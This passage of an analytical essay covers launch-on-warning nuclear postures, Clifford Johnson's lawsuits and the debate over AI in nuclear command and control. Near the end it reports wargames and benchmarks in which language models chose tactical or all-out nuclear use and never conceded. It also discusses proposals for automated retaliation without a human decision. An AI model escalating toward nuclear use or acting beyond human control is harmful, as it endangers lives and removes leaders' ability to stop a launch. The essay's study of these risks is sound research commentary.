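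Both sides can cite Petrov's case. He caught the error less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, at one of the tensest times of the Cold War, which makes the case better evidence for human judgment than any of the American alerts of 1979–80. But the two countries' forces were not on full alert against each other, and Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed only a few missiles. That was lucky. The false display in Colorado in 1979 had shown a mass attack, and a similar error would have removed his main reason for doubt.

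### Estimates of the risk

The American figures can be used to estimate roughly the chance of a serious alert during a crisis. Four Threat Assessment Conferences in 18 months is about 0.22 a month. If they occur at random, and no more often in a crisis, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis is 1 − e^(−0.22), or about 20 per cent. This is the risk of an alert, which is much higher than the risk of a war.

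In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott modelled false alerts as random events that take varying lengths of time to resolve. An alert becomes dangerous in this model if officers have not resolved it by the deadline for a decision. Missiles with shorter flight times bring that deadline forward, so they increase the risk even if false alerts become no more common. The model fits CPSR's concern about speed well, but it requires an assumption about what leaders would do when time ran out.

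Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler dealt with this uncertainty more openly in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They broke the path to war into steps, such as a false alert, a failure to identify it, and a decision to launch, and gave each step a range of probabilities, using public records where these existed and judgment elsewhere. The 90 per cent range for the yearly risk was 0.02 to 7 per cent if leaders might launch on a false alert at any time, and 0.001 to 5 per cent if they would do so only in a crisis.

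The top of the second range is 5,000 times the bottom. Records of past alerts can't narrow it much, because no leader has launched on one and nobody knows how close a leader would come in a worse crisis. The absence of an accidental war doesn't help much either, since by the rule of three, 40 years without one is compatible with a yearly risk as high as about 7 per cent. Launch-on-warning would be very hard to defend if the risk were near the top of these ranges. A risk near the bottom might be worth accepting if the option prevents deliberate attacks, but nobody has measured that benefit either.

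### Clifford Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London living in California, became involved in the issue when the United States deployed cruise missiles in his home country. On 29 February 1984, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, he sued Weinberger. According to his account in Neumann's digest, he wanted the court to declare that having a launch-on-warning capability in peacetime was unconstitutional.

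Johnson claimed that the time between warning and launch was too short for the president or anyone else to exercise competent judgment, so in practice a computer would decide. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Johnson argued that the government had surrendered both powers by setting up a system that could start a war through a computer error. A second count relied on the duty under the United Nations Charter to settle disputes peacefully.

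The district court dismissed the case as a political question, one the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Johnson appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the arguments on 10 July 1985. In the transcript of *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985), the government's lawyer, John Penrose, declined to defend launch-on-warning on its merits. He said the issue was whether a court should consider it at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" (the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans). He said it was a military and diplomatic matter, and that Congress had approved any such capability by funding it.

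The judges tested both sides. When Penrose suggested that a nuclear launch might count as a limited military action because it would not last long, one judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone." A judge also put Johnson's theory more clearly than his own lawyer had, asking whether the decision to build a machine that might launch without any human decision was not in effect a declaration of war. But a judge also made Ellis's argument that the technology to respond would be "a powerful deterrent", and remarked that every machine is fallible, including the car.

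Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, had trouble saying whether the capability already existed or was only a threat, which was a real weakness in the case. Public testimony showed that launch-on-warning was an option, but Johnson had no access to the procedures, and the claim that a computer would decide went beyond what anyone had shown. Hart and Goldwater had written that only trained personnel could order a response to a warning. Johnson argued more convincingly that a person with only a few minutes and a screen may have little real choice. But pressure on the president's judgment does not transfer the president's legal power to a machine.

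A later suit, *Johnson v. Weinberger*, also failed in 1988, when a different Ninth Circuit panel ruled that Johnson lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The judges held that Johnson's injury was hypothetical and shared by everyone else, that his knowledge of computers was "irrelevant" to standing, and that he should take his complaint to the elected branches. This reasoning leaves an odd gap, since no one can sue over a risk that threatens everyone. Because Johnson lacked standing, the court did not rule on whether launch-on-warning was a political question, or whether it was safe or constitutional.

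### Launch postures since the Cold War

Elected leaders have kept the option to launch on warning. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the posture as president, according to the National Security Archive. The Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review repeated Reagan's distinction more plainly, saying that the United States can launch while an attack is under way but does not rely on doing so, because its forces are meant to survive a first strike. According to the Arms Control Association, the launch-under-attack posture for silo-based missiles, which the Pentagon once called "interim", is still in effect.

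Russia has stated its conditions more openly. The National Security Archive takes remarks by President Vladimir Putin in October 2018 as strong evidence of a policy of striking back on warning. The deterrence policy he signed in November 2024 lists "reliable" information about the launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use, and does not require that any missiles land first. The 2024 policy also added reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. Most of these can carry conventional warheads, so Russian officers could correctly detect a large attack and still not know whether it was nuclear.

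## The same disagreement over AI in nuclear command

Military planners increasingly want AI to help with work such as judging whether an incoming attack is nuclear, which requires interpreting a great deal of sensor data within minutes. This has revived CPSR's old disagreement with the Pentagon and extended it to all of nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, computers, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Hardly anyone involved wants a machine to make the final decision, but there is disagreement about how much a machine may do before a person decides.

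### Keeping AI out

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson (2019) argues for excluding AI altogether. Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, wrote the paper for the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation. She credits the safety record of nuclear weapons to cautious designers, who avoided software and used simple mechanical devices to prevent accidental detonation. She calls AI "unassurable" and expects it to remain so for the foreseeable future, even with better methods of analysis. She would use hardware wherever it gives more assurance than software.

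Her main argument is that a system can fail even when all its parts work. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a false signal, as engineers expected. The software followed its requirements and treated the signal as touchdown, so it shut off the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. Testing the legs and the software separately would not have revealed the problem.

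Leveson developed a method for finding such problems by asking how each command could become dangerous even if nothing breaks. In 2005 engineers applied it to American missile defence shortly before deployment and illustrated their findings with a fictional system. In one scenario, a launch station switches from simulators to live interceptors. A test command sent before the control computer registers the change could reach the live weapons. The false alert of November 1979 began similarly, when test data entered a live system.

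This explains why complex systems are dangerous, but it applies to all software, and Leveson concedes that nuclear command can no longer avoid software in critical functions. She says much less about why AI is worse than other software. Her method needs requirements that state what each part should do, so that engineers can ask when doing it would be unsafe. The missing step in her argument is probably that engineers may not have detailed enough requirements for a system that learned its behaviour from examples.

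Leveson's reasoning is close to Borning's, but they drew different lessons from the space shuttle. Borning used its delayed first launch to show that spare computers can cause new faults, while Leveson praises the shuttle's software for its very low error rate in flight, which she attributes to discipline and careful planning. Her endnotes cite neither Borning nor CPSR, so the paper is evidence that another engineer reached much the same conclusion, but not that CPSR persuaded her.

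The documented traces of CPSR are slighter. A University of Washington course website hosts Borning's article, so it has been used in teaching. Borning also thanked Herbert Lin, who later wrote *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), for advice on arms control. But Lin was advising Borning, so this is weak evidence that CPSR influenced the later debate.

### Using AI to gain time

Admiral Richard Correll commands US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which replaced SAC as the command responsible for nuclear forces. In August 2026 he told an intelligence conference in Tampa that the first nation to fully and responsibly harness AI for sensing, analysis, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said AI could give leaders more warning by flagging signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them.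 He also wanted to combine data from space-based sensors and intelligence sources to detect threats better. He said AI would not replace people for key decisions and that the United States had to develop it in a way that "preserves human judgment".

The examples in the speech mostly concern intelligence and planning, where analysts may have days. But the argument is strongest for missile warning, where a machine could help without deciding anything. Radar confirmation would leave only about eight minutes before a launch order had to go out, so a machine that sped up the assessment would give people more time to think. It could also learn to recognise sunlight on high clouds, which caused the Soviet satellite system's false alarm in 1983, or compare outgoing warnings with sensor data, which NORAD's staff could not do in June 1980.

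The president may not get the extra minutes, because a government could use faster processing to make launch-on-warning more practical and launch earlier. Correll also said that adversaries try to compromise hardware and software to shape or delay decisions. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports his view that controlling information may come to matter as much as controlling territory. An enemy who can corrupt a warning system's inputs could mislead the people who read its output.

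Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, also reports Correll's description of a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort, in which the Pentagon is replacing all three parts of the nuclear force, modernising nuclear command and integrating AI at the same time. Experience with the old system will be less useful for predicting how the new one behaves. This is not a reason to leave everything alone, because old equipment has its own dangers, as NORAD showed in 1980.

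### Automating retaliation

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published by War on the Rocks. They argued that new missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an AI system that could detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. The title refers to a Soviet system designed to get a launch order out even if an attack had killed the leadership.

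The proposal won little support from the people who would have had to build it. Within weeks Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before adding AI. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review later committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision.

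The idea still has some force as a theory of deterrence. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. General Ellis valued launch-on-warning because the enemy could not be sure that the United States would hold back. Automation would make the enemy more certain of a launch. But the same loss of human control would leave no one to stop a launch after a false alert. Defending automatic retaliation therefore requires a much more reliable warning system than Ellis needed.

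### What the person in the loop can see

A person can protect against a machine's error only if they can detect it. In June 1980, people could detect the error because the displays contradicted each other.

Borning worried in 1987 that automation would remove such clues. He quoted a defence industry manager who wanted "fully automated methods" to merge many kinds of data into one coherent picture, a process called data fusion. Borning thought that as the data increased and the deadlines shortened, people would have less time to check the result, and that the computers would typically not indicate when they had gone beyond their limits.

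Data fusion can make warnings more accurate, since several weak signals may together establish what none could alone. But the merged picture looks the same whether the sensors agreed or the software resolved their disagreement. An officer who sees only that picture cannot check the individual sensors, the method that worked in 1980. Designers can partly avoid this problem by keeping the separate satellite and radar displays beside the merged one, but someone still needs time to look at them.

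A calculation with invented numbers shows why a more accurate machine may not be safer. Suppose that in one week of a crisis the chance of a false alert is 2 per cent, and that officers would recognise 95 per cent of false alerts. The chance of an unrecognised false alert that week is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. Suppose a new system cuts the chance of a false alert to 0.5 per cent, but its errors are more convincing and officers recognise only 60 per cent of them. The chance of an unrecognised false alert is now 0.005 × 0.4, or 1 in 500, which is twice as high even though false alerts are a quarter as likely.

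Nobody knows the real numbers, but experiments suggest that reliable advice can make people less watchful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

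Students in a laboratory may be more careless than officers who believe that millions of lives depend on them. Experience with AI also matters. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most, so training might help. But Petrov doubted the Soviet warning partly because the system was new, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years would not have that reason for doubt.

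### When nobody wrote the rules

Borning wrote mostly about programs made of rules. After the radar at Thule misidentified echoes from the moon as missiles, engineers could find out how the program handled such echoes and change it. A learned system usually contains no such rule. Engineers give it many examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit. Those numbers also determine how the system responds to an input unlike any of the examples. Nobody chose how they do this or yet fully understands it.

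The training examples replace much of the specification. For missile warning, militaries have decades of data on test launches, space launches and false alarms, but none on a large nuclear attack. Engineers have to simulate such attacks, and their simulations include only what they thought of. If the system makes a mistake, they can retrain it on the case they missed, but retraining changes numbers that the system also uses for other cases, so they have to test those cases again.

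Machine learning does remove one weakness that Borning identified. He expected a battle-management program to give useful answers only in situations that its programmers had anticipated. A current language model can give sensible answers in many situations that nobody prepared it for. It can also give a fluent answer that is wrong, which makes Borning's remark about unmarked limits more important. A confidence score helps only if it is accurate in unfamiliar cases, and the false warning of 1960 came with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent.

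### Tests of current models

General-purpose models still make mistakes on visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses using 2,876 short-answer questions on tasks such as counting, reading text and tracking objects. It excludes ambiguous questions and uses verified answers so that errors reflect poor perception rather than a misunderstood task.

These tasks rely on ordinary eyesight, and a system built to read infrared satellite data could do far better or worse. But even a low error rate would matter in missile warning. If a system were right, say, 97 per cent of the time, it would have misjudged four or five of the 147 possible threats that American warning centres discussed in the 18 months to June 1980.

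Tests of nuclear decision-making concern advice on what to do after a warning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts and put each one to every model five times, for about 380,000 responses. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

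Some of this variation arose because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. An operator could reduce it by always taking the model's most probable answer, but that would mainly hide the uncertainty. Consistency also does not make a model safe. Google's Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, although in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

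The wording of a prompt matters more for missile warning. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A model asked for advice during an apparent missile attack would receive a prompt at least that alarming. But Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so human advisers might show at least as large an increase.

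Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers on both sides of a crisis, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

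The game also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a side's move with a more aggressive one and told only that side. The opponent saw the move and had to guess whether it was deliberate. This is a simple version of Borning's tightly coupled forces, in which each side has to interpret the other's mistakes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident raised an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale.

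These percentages are not predictions. The games had explicit winners, and a leader was told in some prompts that an opportunity might not come again. No people played for comparison. Deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. He calls the set-up deliberately artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. AI companies have since released stronger models. The games do show that a model can be restrained in one test and extremely aggressive in another, so restraint without a deadline is poor evidence of how a model will behave with one.

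### What governments have agreed

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. Their statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI to detect an attack, merge the sensor data and tell the leader what is happening.

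The American posture review of 2022 is broader, because it promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Informing the president presumably includes warning, but the review does not say what the human must be able to see or how long they must have. Congress used narrower language in its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This protects against a launch without human action but does little about a false alert.

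In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which cover much more than launch. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are not legally binding.

The latest commitment is the vaguest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

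Bessent's wording covers more than nuclear launch, and might cover warning if judging an alert to be real counts as a military decision. But requiring only that a person be involved is a low standard. An officer with one minute to approve a merged display would meet it, as would one with ten minutes to compare separate satellite and radar data.
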